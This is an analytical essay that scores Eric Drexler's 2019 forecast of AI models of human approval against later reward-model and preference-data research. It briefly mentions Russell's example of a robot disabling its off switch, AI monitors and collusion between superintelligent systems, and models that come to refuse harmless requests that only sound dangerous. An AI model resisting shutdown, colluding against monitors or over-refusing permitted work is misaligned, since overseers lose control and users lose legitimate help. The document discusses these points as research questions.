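# Drexler's 2019 forecast of machine models of human approval, compared with current AI training

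## The services proposal and what a model of human approval is

Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS, is a model of how artificial intelligence could become general, able to take on any task people want done, without being a single machine mind. Eric Drexler set it out in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report of about two hundred pages that he published in January 2019 at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. In a small part of the report, Drexler argued that machine learning could draw on the existing record of human life, from news and novels to court records, to predict what people approve and disapprove of, and that AI services could use these predictions to stay within limits people accept.

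### Services and agents

Much of the earlier writing on advanced AI was about agents, systems that have a goal, make plans and act in the world to achieve it. The worry is that certain intermediate aims, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. In his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2017) said that a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its own off switch, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If such an agent could also rewrite its own software, its abilities might grow quickly inside one opaque system, and its makers would need to have given it the right goal beforehand.

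Drexler starts with the systems that AI laboratories and companies were already building, which performed tasks such as translating text, recognising speech and searching the web. He calls these systems services, and one service can contain others, as a driverless car contains planning, perception and guidance. AI research is itself a collection of tasks (designing a network, tuning it, testing it), so if AI can gradually automate human tasks, it can automate these too. Progress in AI would then speed up further progress through many separate tools and the people who use them, without any system having to rewrite itself.

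A set of AI services that can build new services can in principle grow to meet any demand, which is what "comprehensive" means in the name Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Drexler (2019) made the same point in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a workshop that same month, where he wrote that the C in CAIS plays the role of the G in AGI (artificial general intelligence).

Drexler grants that people will want AI systems that plan and act, and he includes task-focused agents among the products of a services economy. But he denies that general capability has to come from an agent with open-ended goals. He also does not present CAIS as inherently safe. Bad actors could use the services, companies could build addictive products with them, and someone could use them to develop a dangerous agent. The slides call the account "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", which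 is fair, since it describes how AI development worked in the late 2010s and recommends that developers keep working that way.

Drexler especially wants developers to keep their practice of separating a system's development from its use. Developers train a translation program, test it and release it. The released program does not include the machinery for training translation programs, and it does not change itself as it works. This makes the product leaner and lets developers put far more data and computing power into building the system than any single use would justify. They can also pool experience from many copies, so the developers of driverless cars can learn from millions of miles of driving a day. Perhaps most important to Drexler, a stable product with a specific purpose is well suited to thorough testing before release. The separation would protect an approval model in particular,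 since a system that cannot modify the model cannot loosen the standard its overseers hold it to.

### Translation as the model case

A system that predicts human approval would need to know a great deal about human life. Drexler uses machine translation to argue that a system can have such broad knowledge without being hard to control. To translate well across all subjects, a system needs some grasp of sport, chemistry, history, people's motives and the allusions they make. The translation systems of the time learned a limited version of this knowledge from large, general collections of text. In its experiments, Google trained one on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and a version with 278 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) handled twelve language pairs about as well as separate systems of the same size handled one pair each. Inside the multilingual systems, sentences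 with the same meaning had similar representations whatever their language.

Despite that breadth, the task is small: the system takes in text, returns a translation, and the episode ends. If developers optimise the system for quality and efficiency, computation spent on anything other than the translation is waste, which training discourages. So Drexler expects that a system with superhuman knowledge of the world could still be only a translator.

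Nobody wrote a formal definition of translation. The training data and the scoring method define the task implicitly, and that turned out to be enough. Nobody can write a formal definition of acceptable conduct either, so if approval is to become a machine-learning task, it will have to be defined the same way.

It is less clear how far the translation example generalises. Translation is a favourable case because its input and output are bounded and there are plenty of examples of good translations. Drexler leaves open how many other tasks are like it, and he adds that a similar understanding of the world could bring enormous risks if used by autonomous corporations that maximise profit without constraint. He claims only that broad knowledge is not dangerous in itself and that a great deal depends on the task developers use it for.

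### What an approval model does

An approval model is a learned model that predicts whether people would approve or disapprove of an action, plan, event or answer. Suppose a gardening service is asked to get more sunlight to a bed of tomatoes, and one of its candidate plans is to cut down the neighbour's hedge while she is on holiday. The service sends a description of the plan to the approval model, which predicts that nearly everyone would object. For a second plan, trimming the branches that hang over the fence, the model might predict that opinion would be divided. A good approval model would report that division instead of only an average. Drexler lists disagreement, along with approval and disapproval, among the things such models should predict.

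The model outputs a prediction about people. It has no goal involving the tomatoes, and it neither chooses a plan nor carries one out. It also works only from the description it receives. If the hedge was holding up a bank of earth and no other part of the system predicted the landslip, the approval model's output won't account for it. Drexler himself distinguishes predicting how people would respond to an event from predicting the event.

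Within CAIS, an approval model is a component that other services consult. In Drexler's sketch of an engineering-design service, one part talks with the client, another turns the client's wishes into a technical specification, and a third generates designs, simulates them and scores them against a list of constraints. Some of those constraints are tacit. A client who orders a footbridge will not think to mention that its floodlights should not shine into nearby bedrooms. A model of what people object to could help fill in such gaps, alongside human overseers. A service that builds other services could use the same model earlier, when its developers are deciding what a new product is allowed to do.

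A component that only gives estimates makes a system safer to the extent that the rest of the system consults it, describes its plans honestly and fully, and acts on the estimates. Safety therefore depends on the design of the surrounding system as well as the quality of the predictions.

### Russell, Christiano and Armstrong

Drexler says in his preface that he made little effort to assign scholarly credit for ideas, but in the pages on approval he names three researchers whose work his proposal builds on or would help.

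Drexler takes from Stuart Russell the observation that the raw material already exists. He quotes Russell as saying that nearly all writing is about "people doing things, and other people having opinions about it". Drexler gives no source for those words, though Russell used a very similar line in his 2017 talk, in which the other people are "getting upset about it". Russell had made the same point in a 2015 Quanta Magazine interview, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, where he called books, films and the web an incredible resource for learning human values, since they record who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why. He had in mind inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes behaviour and infers the goal behind it. For example, a robot that sees someone grind beans every morning should infer that the person values coffee. Approval prediction would add something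 more modest, an estimate of how people would judge a particular act, which a service could use without anyone first working out everything those people value. Russell said after his 2017 talk that books are biased evidence because they are mostly about kings, princes and elite white men, and this weakness carries over to Drexler's version.

In 2014, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had proposed building agents that act on human approval. His essay *Approval directed agents* was motivated by the concern that goal-directed machines as clever as people would shape the future around their own objectives. He proposed instead, as he restated it in *Abstract approval-direction*, an agent that picks whichever action its human operator would rate most highly upon reflection. The agent needs no goal about the distant future, because it maximises the operator's opinion of its next action.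 However, an operator can rate only so many actions, and the agent will eventually meet a situation unlike any of those rated. Drexler suggests that a general model of human approval could then supply a strong prior, meaning a starting assumption that holds until more specific evidence arrives. For example, an operator's approval of polite reminders about unpaid bills does not settle whether the agent may telephone a debtor's employer. A model that has learned how people in general feel about such calls would give the agent some guidance.

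Drexler cites Stuart Armstrong's 2017 work on low-impact AI, a system that does its job while changing as little else of importance as possible. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists "avoiding side effects" as one of five practical research problems. It is hard to specify which effects count. A delivery robot that crosses a hallway stirs the air and wears down the carpet a little, and nobody minds. If it leaves the front door open and the dog gets out, the household minds very much, although the change is no larger by most physical measures. Drexler suggests that a model of approval implicitly contains a model of what people regard as significant, which a low-impact system could use to distinguish effects that matter, like the dog's escape, from those that don't, like the wear on the carpet.

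These proposals use approval differently. Christiano's design uses predicted approval to choose every action, so an error in the predictions directly affects behaviour. In Armstrong's, approval would help limit the damage from a system that gets its main task from elsewhere. Drexler's report allows for both uses.

### Machine learning in January 2019

The report grew out of documents that Drexler circulated between December 2016 and November 2018. Its technical examples, such as translation systems, driverless cars and programs that search for better network designs, date from those years. OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model, a month after the report appeared. Drexler was writing before systems that predict text had become the usual foundation for AI products, and he imagined that researchers would set out to build a model that had absorbed the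 opinions in news, fiction and philosophy.

Learning from human judgments already existed in a narrower form. In 2017 Christiano and several colleagues showed that a system could learn difficult tasks using a model that predicted a human observer's approval, which they trained on people's comparisons of the system's behaviour. Drexler mentions the result in a footnote. Two months before his report, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) turned this work into a research programme centred on how to create agents that behave as their users intend. The people in such experiments gave new judgments about what one system had just done. Drexler wanted a model with much wider scope, and he expected most of its training data to come from text and video that people had already produced for other reasons.

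Both kinds of data have a place in the way developers now build language models, and four terms are needed to follow it.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers adjust the model on a very large body of text until it predicts the next piece of text well. The resulting model has learned a good deal about the world and people's opinions, but it continues text and does not reliably do what a user asks.

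Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant or an agent. Developers train it first on examples of good responses and later by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely.

A reward model scores answers, and developers use those scores as the reward when they train another model. They train the reward model on comparisons in which a person or an AI system has picked the better of two answers, so that it scores the preferred kind of answer higher.

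An AI-feedback critic is a language model that judges or criticises outputs in place of a human rater. Its developers give it written principles or criteria and can use its judgments to train another system or to catch bad answers before anyone sees them.

The reward model resembles the 2017 work more closely than the critic does, because it depends on judgments collected for the purpose. In one respect, though, the critic is closer to Drexler's idea, because to apply a principle such as "avoid needless cruelty" to a new case, it has to rely on what pretraining extracted from people's long written record of describing cruelty and objecting to it.

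## What the 2019 report claims, and how to score it

Drexler discusses approval models mainly in Section 22, which takes up about three of the report's two hundred pages. He previews the idea in the introduction (I.8) and returns to it at the end of his discussion of translation (21.8), in a chapter on how people can guide AI development (23.5, 23.9 and 23.10) and in a chapter on engineering design (26.9). His argument is spread across these passages, which together contain eight claims that can be checked separately. The numbering below is not Drexler's.

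| | Claim | Where in the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Existing text and video, plus crowd-sourced hard cases, can teach a system what people approve of | I.8, 22.3, 22.4, 23.5 |
| 2 | The predictions can be broad, and good enough to supply common-sense defaults | I.8, 22.1, 22.3 |
| 3 | The predictions can cover disagreement between people | I.8, 22.6 |
| 4 | The predictions can serve as strong priors, both when developers define a system's objectives and when a system generalises from specific human approvals | I.8, 21.8, 22.5, 23.5, 26.9 |
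| 5 | The predictions can constrain an agent's plans and actions, as regards consequences that someone has predicted | 21.8, 22.1, 22.3, 23.5, 23.10, 26.9 |
| 6 | Concern is easier to predict than approval, so expected concern combined with uncertain approval should prompt a question to a person | 23.9 |
| 7 | Approval models can come before advanced agents and need not be agents | I.8, 22.1, 22.2 |
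| 8 | Separating development from use protects approval models from perverse feedback loops | I.8 |

### What the predictions draw on and cover

For training data (claim 1), Drexler points to almost everything people record, including news, tweets, sitcoms, CCTV footage, legal codes and works of moral philosophy. He estimates that this material reflects millions of person-years of real and imagined actions and events, and of people's responses to them. Fiction is useful because it covers acts too rare or strange to appear in the news.

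Even in Drexler's version, the existing record is not quite enough, and he expected developers to collect new judgments where the model is weakest. An online system could challenge people to "fool the AI" by inventing cases in which it wrongly predicts approval, and developers could then train the model on those cases.

Claim 2 concerns the quality of the models, which Drexler describes as "limited yet broad". A model can help a service choose common-sense defaults, which it follows when nobody has told it otherwise, without being right about everything. For example, someone who asks a service to book a family holiday will not think to say that the children's room should be in the same hotel as the parents'. Drexler notes that the necessary quality of judgment will vary by task, and he thinks the criteria for approval may be fairly straightforward for self-driving cars.

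Disagreement (claim 3) has the least support in the text. Drexler mentions it in the introduction and otherwise writes only, in Section 22, that models for broad use must account for the diversity of human preferences and for what people think of one another's preferences. The second requirement makes the task harder than tallying preferences. A woman who dislikes tattoos may still object to a service that refuses to book her neighbour a tattoo appointment, but a model that had learned only her dislike would predict that she approves of the refusal.

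### What the predictions are for

Drexler thinks explicit rules and direct instructions will be inadequate for some tasks, because avoiding bad behaviour in them takes a broad understanding of what people want. A prior (claim 4) would supply that understanding. His chapter on engineering design describes three uses for it. A model of people's concerns would keep designers from overlooking something important, a model of approval would include standard useful features by default, and a model of disapproval would drop options with foreseeable and excessive bad effects. If the client wants a playground, for example, the first might lead designers to consider the busy road beside the site, the second might add shade and benches, and the third might rule out a dark metal slide that would burn children in July.

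The other use of a prior is to generalise from specific approvals, as in Christiano's approval-directed agents. Drexler calls the priors "strong" but doesn't say how much evidence should overturn them. This leaves open how to design a model that a client with odd but harmless tastes can easily overrule, but a client who wants to poison a rival cannot.

Predictions of human approval can also limit what a system does (claim 5), either by ruling out a plan (a hard constraint) or by counting against it (a soft constraint). Since the model predicts approval and not events, it can flag a perverse plan only if the plan's description includes the bad consequences. Drexler describes such models in one place as suited to judging intended consequences, but in the design chapter he also includes unintended effects if they are predictable. The important distinction is therefore between predicted and unpredicted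 effects.

Drexler also proposes having AI systems monitor plans and actions, warn of problems and sometimes intervene. He expects this to work even when both the monitor and the monitored system are superintelligent. That expectation depends on his argument elsewhere in the report that systems with different histories and objectives will find it hard to collude, and that a single dissenting critic can expose those that try.

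Claim 6, on when to ask a person, takes up only one paragraph but may be the easiest to test by experiment. Suppose a hospital-planning service proposes moving a maternity ward to a site twenty miles away. A model might put the chance that local people would approve near 50% and the chance that they would care near 100%. Drexler expects this pattern to be general, so even an imperfect model of approval should contain a more reliable model of concern.

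The service should ask a person when it expects people to care about an action but is unsure whether they would approve. If it cannot tell which colour people would prefer for a storeroom, it can go ahead, because hardly anyone minds. If it considers closing the emergency department overnight without notice, it can drop the idea without asking, because people would obviously disapprove. Drexler wants human advice "without overuse", so a system that asked about everything would also fail his test. Developers could also let many copies of a system learn from one person's answer, so that other people wouldn't have to answer the same question.

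### What kind of system an approval model is

Section 22 contains one plain forecast, in claim 7, where Drexler writes that advanced machine learning will come before advanced AI agents. His argument supports only the weaker conclusion that automated AI research could produce superintelligent systems without using agents. The order matters for safety because an approval model would come too late if the agents it was meant to restrain already existed. The other half of claim 7, that a predictor of approval need not be an agent, is easier to accept.

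Claim 8 is a single sentence in the introduction, which Drexler does not develop in Section 22. It covers only loops "involving self-modification". A frozen approval model does not protect against a different loop, in which developers train another system to score well on the model's predictions and that system learns whatever earns a high score. Drexler does warn elsewhere in the report that competition can favour seductive systems.

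### How much Drexler commits himself to

In these passages, Drexler mostly writes about what "could" or "can" happen, without giving dates or naming anyone who will build the models. His central sentence is about what "superintelligent-level" machine learning could produce. Taken literally, it is almost impossible to refute, because a failure at any lower level of ability does not count against it. However, he later asks readers to consider a range of technology, starting with the methods of the time.

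Drexler acknowledges that criteria for approval may be "intractable" for tasks that might have broad effects on human affairs. People disagree, for example, about how a city should spend its transport budget over twenty years, even though nearly everyone agrees that a car should not mount the pavement. He accepts that the classic problems of aligning AI with human values return for such broad tasks, but thinks approval models could still substantially reduce some of them. One is perverse instantiation, in which a system satisfies the literal wording of a goal in a way its makers would hate.

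This is hard to reconcile with the introduction, where Drexler includes strategic advice to powerful actors among the services that approval models could guide. Few services have broader effects on human affairs. Drexler claims more in the introduction than Section 22 supports, and the narrower claim in Section 22 is fairer to score.

Like the rest of the report, the argument is partly a recommendation. Drexler names predictive models of approval among the research directions that deserve emphasis, which suggests he didn't think they were coming anyway. In *Take 6*, a later forum post, a critic found many interesting predictions in the report and many totally wrong ones, and pointed out that Drexler relies on predictions about how societies will adapt to AI. Drexler ends his chapter on human guidance by cautioning that the potential he describes "by no means assures the desired outcome".

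### What reviewers made of it in 2019

The first reviewers mostly argued about services and agents and paid little attention to approval models. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's January 2019 summary concentrated on the earlier chapters because he found them more important for understanding the core model. He gave approval models one sentence, which said, as an example of good development practice, that developers could try to use them as a sanity check on every plan. This covers only part of claim 5.

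In the discussion below his post, Shah wrote that safety in a CAIS world already depends on services that evaluate objectives and make sure people would approve of them. He thought developers could fairly easily add services that consider people's blind spots or how disruptive a new technology would be. Wei Dai asked how anyone would build these services. He argued that there is little training data for new technologies and that history is a poor guide to new social situations. Shah replied that he could not really explain how to build them.

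Wei Dai's example was about forecasting disruption, but the objection also applies to approval models. The record of human opinion covers the past, so it will help least with things that have no precedent. The science fiction and crowd-sourced hypotheticals that Drexler suggests partly answer this objection, since they contain reactions to things that have not happened. But those reactions may not match what people would feel if the things did happen.

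In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), Richard Ngo mainly doubted that developers could combine separate, limited services into something that competes with a unified agent. He did not discuss the approval argument, but two of his remarks are relevant to it. He thought a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding law as people do. An approval model could likewise do well on familiar cases for reasons that don't hold in unfamiliar ones. He also expected strong pressure to take people out of the loop for efficiency, which would work against asking for their advice.

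Scott Alexander did not mention approval models either when he reviewed the report that August in *Book Review*. He did raise Paul Christiano's worry that AI services will be better at objective targets, such as clicks or profits, than at vague ones, such as giving users real value. Alexander thought this fitted the spirit of Drexler's concerns but wrote that Drexler did not specifically discuss it. Section 22 is arguably the closest reply, because an approval model would turn a vague standard into something a system can learn from examples. The reply is incomplete because Drexler considers the criteria intractable for some of the tasks where the worry is greatest.

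Peter McCluskey dealt with approval most directly in *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), where he asked how much CAIS depends on good estimates of human approval. He answered "Probably not too much", provided that experts know how good the estimates are and are willing and able to restrict access to the riskier high-level services.

McCluskey gave the example of an AI system told to cure cancer and then left alone. It might misjudge what people would accept and choose to freeze patients or upload their minds. Under Drexler's approach, people would use a lot of help from AI to break the job into narrower goals and check that each was compatible with human welfare. McCluskey guessed that this might delay a cure by hours or months. In his account, approval models are one safeguard among several, and knowing their error rate may be as useful as reducing it.

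### The scoring rule

The reviewers did not propose a test for the approval argument, and Drexler's use of "could" does not provide one. Scoring each claim fairly requires answering three questions about it.

The best evidence on whether models can predict human approval comes from comparing their predictions with the judgments of real people on cases the models have not seen.

To judge whether developers do what the 2019 report describes, we give more weight to what AI companies say about their own training and products than to a prototype in a research paper.

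Does it make systems safer? Ideally somebody has compared a system's behaviour with and without the approval model.

The answers lead to one of four marks:

- **Met:** models can do it, developers do it in systems that people use, and there is evidence that those systems are safer as a result.
- **Partly met:** models can do it to some extent, but developers seldom do, or the gain in safety is small, disputed or unmeasured.
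- **Not met:** models fail at it, or experience contradicts the claim.
- **Untested:** nobody has published a test or described a practice that bears on it.

Claim 6 would be partly met if a model predicted very well which plans would worry people, but companies used a fixed list of commands to decide when their agents should ask for permission. The questions need adapting for the last two claims. For claim 7, the first question becomes whether useful approval models existed before capable agents did. For claim 8, it becomes whether keeping the model fixed during use stops the loops Drexler had in mind.

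Vague wording can mislead scoring, because almost any success will satisfy it. Shah, who had read the report three or four times before he summarised it, said two years later that it is often hard to tell exactly what Drexler is arguing. Even a program that predicts only that people disapprove of murder provides a common-sense constraint of a sort, so cases where a simple rule would fail are a better test.

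Overall accuracy can mislead here too. If people would accept 95 of the 100 actions an agent proposes, a model that approves everything is right 95 per cent of the time but wrongly approves all five that they would reject.

Drexler knew of the 2017 experiments with reward models by Christiano and colleagues, so the spread of reward models since then does not by itself confirm his forecast. He earns credit where developers have gone beyond those experiments in a direction he proposed, for example by drawing on the existing record of human opinion, by covering conduct in general instead of one task at a time, or by using predictions of approval to check plans as well as to train systems.

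### Drexler's own grade in 2023

In 2023 Drexler summarised most of the report section by section and commented on how it had aged. On Section 22 he wrote, "This has happened". His evidence was that large language models provide models of human approval, which people can improve and apply. He wrote that an AI system that at least tries to serve people could consult such a model and conclude that it should not maximise paperclips or make people happy by forced brain surgery. He added that most AI nightmare scenarios involve felonies, so consulting the law seems useful too.

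Under the scoring rule, this answers one question out of three. Language models can predict approval, at least in easy cases such as forced brain surgery. People can apply the predictions, but that does not show that developers were applying them, and Drexler offered no evidence that systems had become safer. His claim also covers only systems that attempt to serve people, which excludes the systems that safety researchers worry about most. However, the ability arrived earlier than his wording required, since the original sentence was about superintelligent-level machine learning and the language models of 2023 were well short of that.

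He did not mention reward models in his comments on Section 22. In his comments on Section 18, he mentioned reinforcement learning from human feedback, which normally uses them. He used it there to illustrate that a reward is a way of adjusting a model's parameters, not something the model seeks.

Drexler put Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic that relies on an AI-feedback critic, under Section 10, on the automation of AI research. He used it as an example of how AI support for AI development can contribute to safety. So he put the two techniques that most resemble working approval models under other headings, and based his verdict on what language models know.

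He gave the rest of the argument less attention. He described the chapter on human guidance, which includes the claim about concern and the idea of AI monitors, as "generally aligned with what we see today", without grading its parts. He skipped the chapter on engineering design. Under Section 12, he conceded that general agentic systems might be more directly accessible than people had thought, which weakens the case that approval models would arrive well before such systems.

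Drexler also admitted that technology based on language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a retrospective by another writer from the same year, similarly faults the report for neglecting foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. Its author had the impression from the report that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy.

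Drexler did not foresee that pretraining would supply much of the knowledge of human opinion that he thought someone would have to build deliberately. This helped his forecast about approval prediction, but it also makes claim 1 harder to score, because a finished model combines what it learned from the existing record with what it learned from new judgments in post-training.

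## Collecting the data: existing text, votes, paid comparisons and hard cases

Claim 1 is that existing text and video, plus some crowd-sourced hard cases, can teach a system what people approve of. Developers of language models now use four relevant kinds of data: ordinary text, votes and verdicts on public forums, comparisons that they commission from paid raters or generate with AI systems, and cases that people write to make a model fail. Only the comparisons fall outside Drexler's proposal, so the more a working approval model depends on them, the less it supports his claim.

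### Ordinary text

For pretraining, developers gather nearly every kind of text, including text that expresses people's opinions. Anthropic trained the models described in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Most came from filtered web pages and internet books, and about a tenth were Python code.

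In the same work, the researchers began each conversation with a long prompt of 14 invented exchanges between a person and a helpful assistant. Two of the researchers had written it without much planning, and none of the exchanges showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation. The models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway. Since the prompt never mentioned the subject, they presumably learned most of what people consider harmful from pretraining.

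Ordinary text contains the opinions of many different people. In his 2023 retrospective, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler noted that models fresh from pretraining can imitate people of very different psychology and culture, with only a weak tendency towards any one of them. A model that can write both the complaint about a noisy party and the host's indignant reply has learned what each person would approve of. Its developers still have to specify whose approval they want, and for that they need data that includes people's judgments.

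Video is harder to judge. Drexler included sitcoms and CCTV footage in his existing record, but all the preference data discussed below is text.

### Votes on public forums

Readers of question-and-answer sites vote answers up or down, so the votes often show which of two answers to the same question readers judged better. These votes are part of the existing record as Drexler described it, because people cast them for their own reasons and without being paid.

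Askell and colleagues used votes in a stage they called preference model pretraining. It comes after ordinary pretraining and before the model learns from a small set of purpose-made comparisons. Most of their data came from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites about programming, mathematics and many other subjects. They gave each answer a score:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the questioner accepted the answer

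An answer with 7 upvotes that the questioner accepted scores log₂(8) + 1 = 4. If an unaccepted answer to the same question has 1 upvote, it scores 1, and the pair trains the model to prefer the accepted answer. An unaccepted answer with 15 upvotes would also score 4, so it could not form a pair with the accepted one. Going from 1 upvote to 3 adds as much to the score as going from 7 to 15, because the scale is logarithmic. Any answer with a negative vote total scores −1.

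This rule produced 5.8 million training pairs. The researchers added 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments and 1.4 million pairs from Wikipedia. Each Wikipedia pair came from an edit that reversed suspected vandalism, and the restored text counted as the better one.

They then replaced each ranking with two simpler training examples, one labeling the better text good and the other labeling the worse text bad. This worked better than the rankings, by about 5 percentage points when the later stage had 500 comparisons and 2 points when it had 5,000. They attributed this to a model often having to unlearn one community's detailed ranking before it can learn another group's.

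Training on forum votes helped models with tasks that had little to do with the forums, such as judging summaries and answering everyday moral questions. With only 500 comparisons to learn from, models above roughly a billion parameters improved significantly, while smaller ones did not appear to benefit. But training on the votes alone transferred badly, and the method worked only when the researchers also trained the model to imitate the better text in each pair. They suspected that a model trained only to pick the better text relies on trivial cues such as length.

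Votes also reflect things other than quality. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, pointed out that an answer's position on the page influences readers and that popular answers attract further votes. When they trained a small model on upvotes alone, it gave low scores to ChatGPT answers that people rated highly. On one set of human comparisons, it chose the preferred answer 51.1% of the time, which is close to chance, while always choosing the longer answer would have been right 56.7% of the time.

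### WorldPM

That model had only about 220 million parameters, so it may have failed because it was too small. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with far larger models at Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba.

They first compared three forums. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each one and measured how often each model picked the better answer on tests unrelated to the forums. They also tested ArmoRM, an existing open reward model, for reference.

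| Training data | Choices by chatbot users | Answers with a checkable result | RMB (helpfulness and harmlessness) | RewardBench (chat, reasoning and safety) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 77.0 |
| ArmoRM, for reference | 60.2 | 64.3 | 72.3 | 89.8 |

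The model trained on Stack Exchange votes beat those trained on other forums on every test. It scored close to the purpose-built model and beat it on two tests. A model trained only on votes from the mathematics board did almost as well as the one trained on the whole site. Wang and colleagues conclude that human preferences transfer from one subject to another. A more cautious reading is that people like correct, relevant and clear answers on any subject, and that votes on mathematics are enough to teach a model this. Such votes would not necessarily teach it which acts people find cruel or intrusive.

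The model learned about as much from pairs separated by one or two votes as from pairs separated by eleven or more.

The main experiment used about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The researchers tracked test loss, which is low when a model gives a high probability to the answer people preferred (about 0.11 if it gives 90%, and 0.69 if it gives 50%). They sorted their tests into three groups.

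Adversarial tests contain polished answers with a hidden flaw, such as an inserted factual error or a drift off topic. Loss fell steadily with more data at every model size.

Objective tests, such as coding, mathematics and science questions, have right answers. The smallest model did not improve on any of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the largest model improved on all of them.

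On subjective tests, which depend on what people or an AI judge preferred, loss soon stopped falling, and on some it rose. This was true whether the preferences came from users of Chatbot Arena (a public site where people compare the answers of two chatbots), trained annotators or GPT-4.

The last result matters most for Drexler's forecast, since approval is subjective. Wang and colleagues suspected that style was the cause. Early in training, their model was right 82% of the time when voters had preferred the longer answer and only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. With more data, it relied less on length and caught up on the shorter answers, but many raters do like long answers, so it then disagreed with them more often. Correcting statistically for length and formatting revealed an advantage for the largest model, but it hardly changed the results on the trained annotators'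 ratings, where more data still didn't help. Style therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the researchers left the question open.

Safety test results were also mixed. With more votes, the models got better at handling harmful requests until their performance leveled off. Late in training, they did worse on harmless requests that only sound dangerous, such as questions about weapons in a video game.

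The researchers also used the vote-trained model as a starting point for ordinary reward models, which they trained on three existing preference datasets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 comparisons. The votes helped most where comparisons were scarce. At 72 billion parameters, starting from the vote-trained model raised agreement with the choices of Chatbot Arena users from 64.8% to 66.7% with the smallest dataset, and from 68.1% to 68.9% with the largest. Training on 800,000 comparisons without the votes therefore worked better than training on 15 million vote pairs and then 7,000 comparisons.

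Finally, they tried it in Qwen's own training process. They built two reward models from in-house comparisons, starting only one of the models from the forum votes, and used each to train a language model. They reported gains of 4 to 8% on in-house evaluations, which is accurate for coding (7.9 points), following instructions (5.0) and creative writing (4.6), but not for mathematics (2.3) or open-ended questions (1.1). An AI model judges these evaluations, following the method of a public benchmark, so the gains are not direct evidence of human approval. They do show that a major developer found a use for the existing record in 2025, as a supplement to its own comparisons.

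### Verdicts on conduct

Stack Exchange votes mostly measure whether an answer is useful, while Drexler wanted a model of what people think of actions and events. Some researchers have collected judgments of that kind. For *Scruples* (2020), Lourie, Le Bras and Choi gathered about 32,000 stories and 625,000 reader verdicts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. They kept the distribution of verdicts for each story. For *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), Forbes, Hwang and colleagues paid people to write about 292,000 rules of thumb for everyday situations, for example that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning.

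Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), mostly at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, combined these and similar collections into 1.7 million judgments and used them to train *Delphi*, a model that gives a moral verdict on a described act. This is probably the closest anyone has come to building Drexler's approval model as he imagined it. Askell and colleagues called it the work most similar to their own, but Delphi learned about ethics from ethical data, while they looked for transfer to ethics from distant subjects. They left the quarrels forum out of their Reddit data because it overlapped with a commonsense morality test they wanted to use.

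AI companies instead drew on the vote-based work in their training. A chatbot developer needs to rank answers, and a model that only judges descriptions of acts does not do that directly.

### What votes add to written criteria

If people could state all the criteria behind their votes, developers could give those criteria to an AI-feedback critic and ignore the votes. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they can, using 317 million judgments on 2.8 million texts. Like Drexler, they wanted judgments people had already made in the course of life. Their data includes votes on jokes and answers, editors' choices of front-page stories, and decisions to accept a scientific paper or grant a patent.

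The researchers compared three models on each of 42 prediction tasks. The first could use only what a program can check, such as a text's length or whether code compiles. The second could also use written criteria that a language model applied, such as whether a paper compares its method with suitable alternatives. The third learned directly from the texts and the judgments. If the third model predicts better than the second, people share preferences that the criteria leave out.

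Because they might have missed some good criteria, the researchers searched for more with several automatic methods and estimated how many were still missing, using a technique like the one ecologists use to count fish. If earlier rounds of the search had already found nearly every criterion in the latest round, few useful ones are likely to remain.

Written criteria did not account for all of the predictable preference in any field. They accounted for at least 85% of it in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but as little as 61% in fields such as creative writing and peer review. Community votes were the hardest to capture in written criteria and expert selections the easiest, and the unexplained share tended to grow as more people took part in a judgment. The models that learned directly from the judgments also agreed more closely with people.

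This supports Drexler's preference for learning from the record over writing rules, but indirectly, because the judgments are about the merit of texts, not whether acts are acceptable. Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the gap consists of tacit knowledge, only that they have ruled out several other explanations.

Votes also reflect the community that casts them. Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *PrefPalette*, studied data from 680 Reddit communities and found that a history forum rewards long answers, while a forum for stories of malicious compliance rewards sarcasm. Their data dates from January 2023, and they describe it as the last publicly available licensed Reddit collection. Drexler assumed that the existing record would stay available, but researchers without their own licence may be unable to get the most opinionated parts of it.

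### Comparisons made for the purpose

In his Future of Humanity Institute report, Drexler expected widely used services to learn from people's responses, including their criticism and advice. His forecast did not depend on paid comparisons. Chatbot Arena resembles such services because its users judge answers to their own questions.

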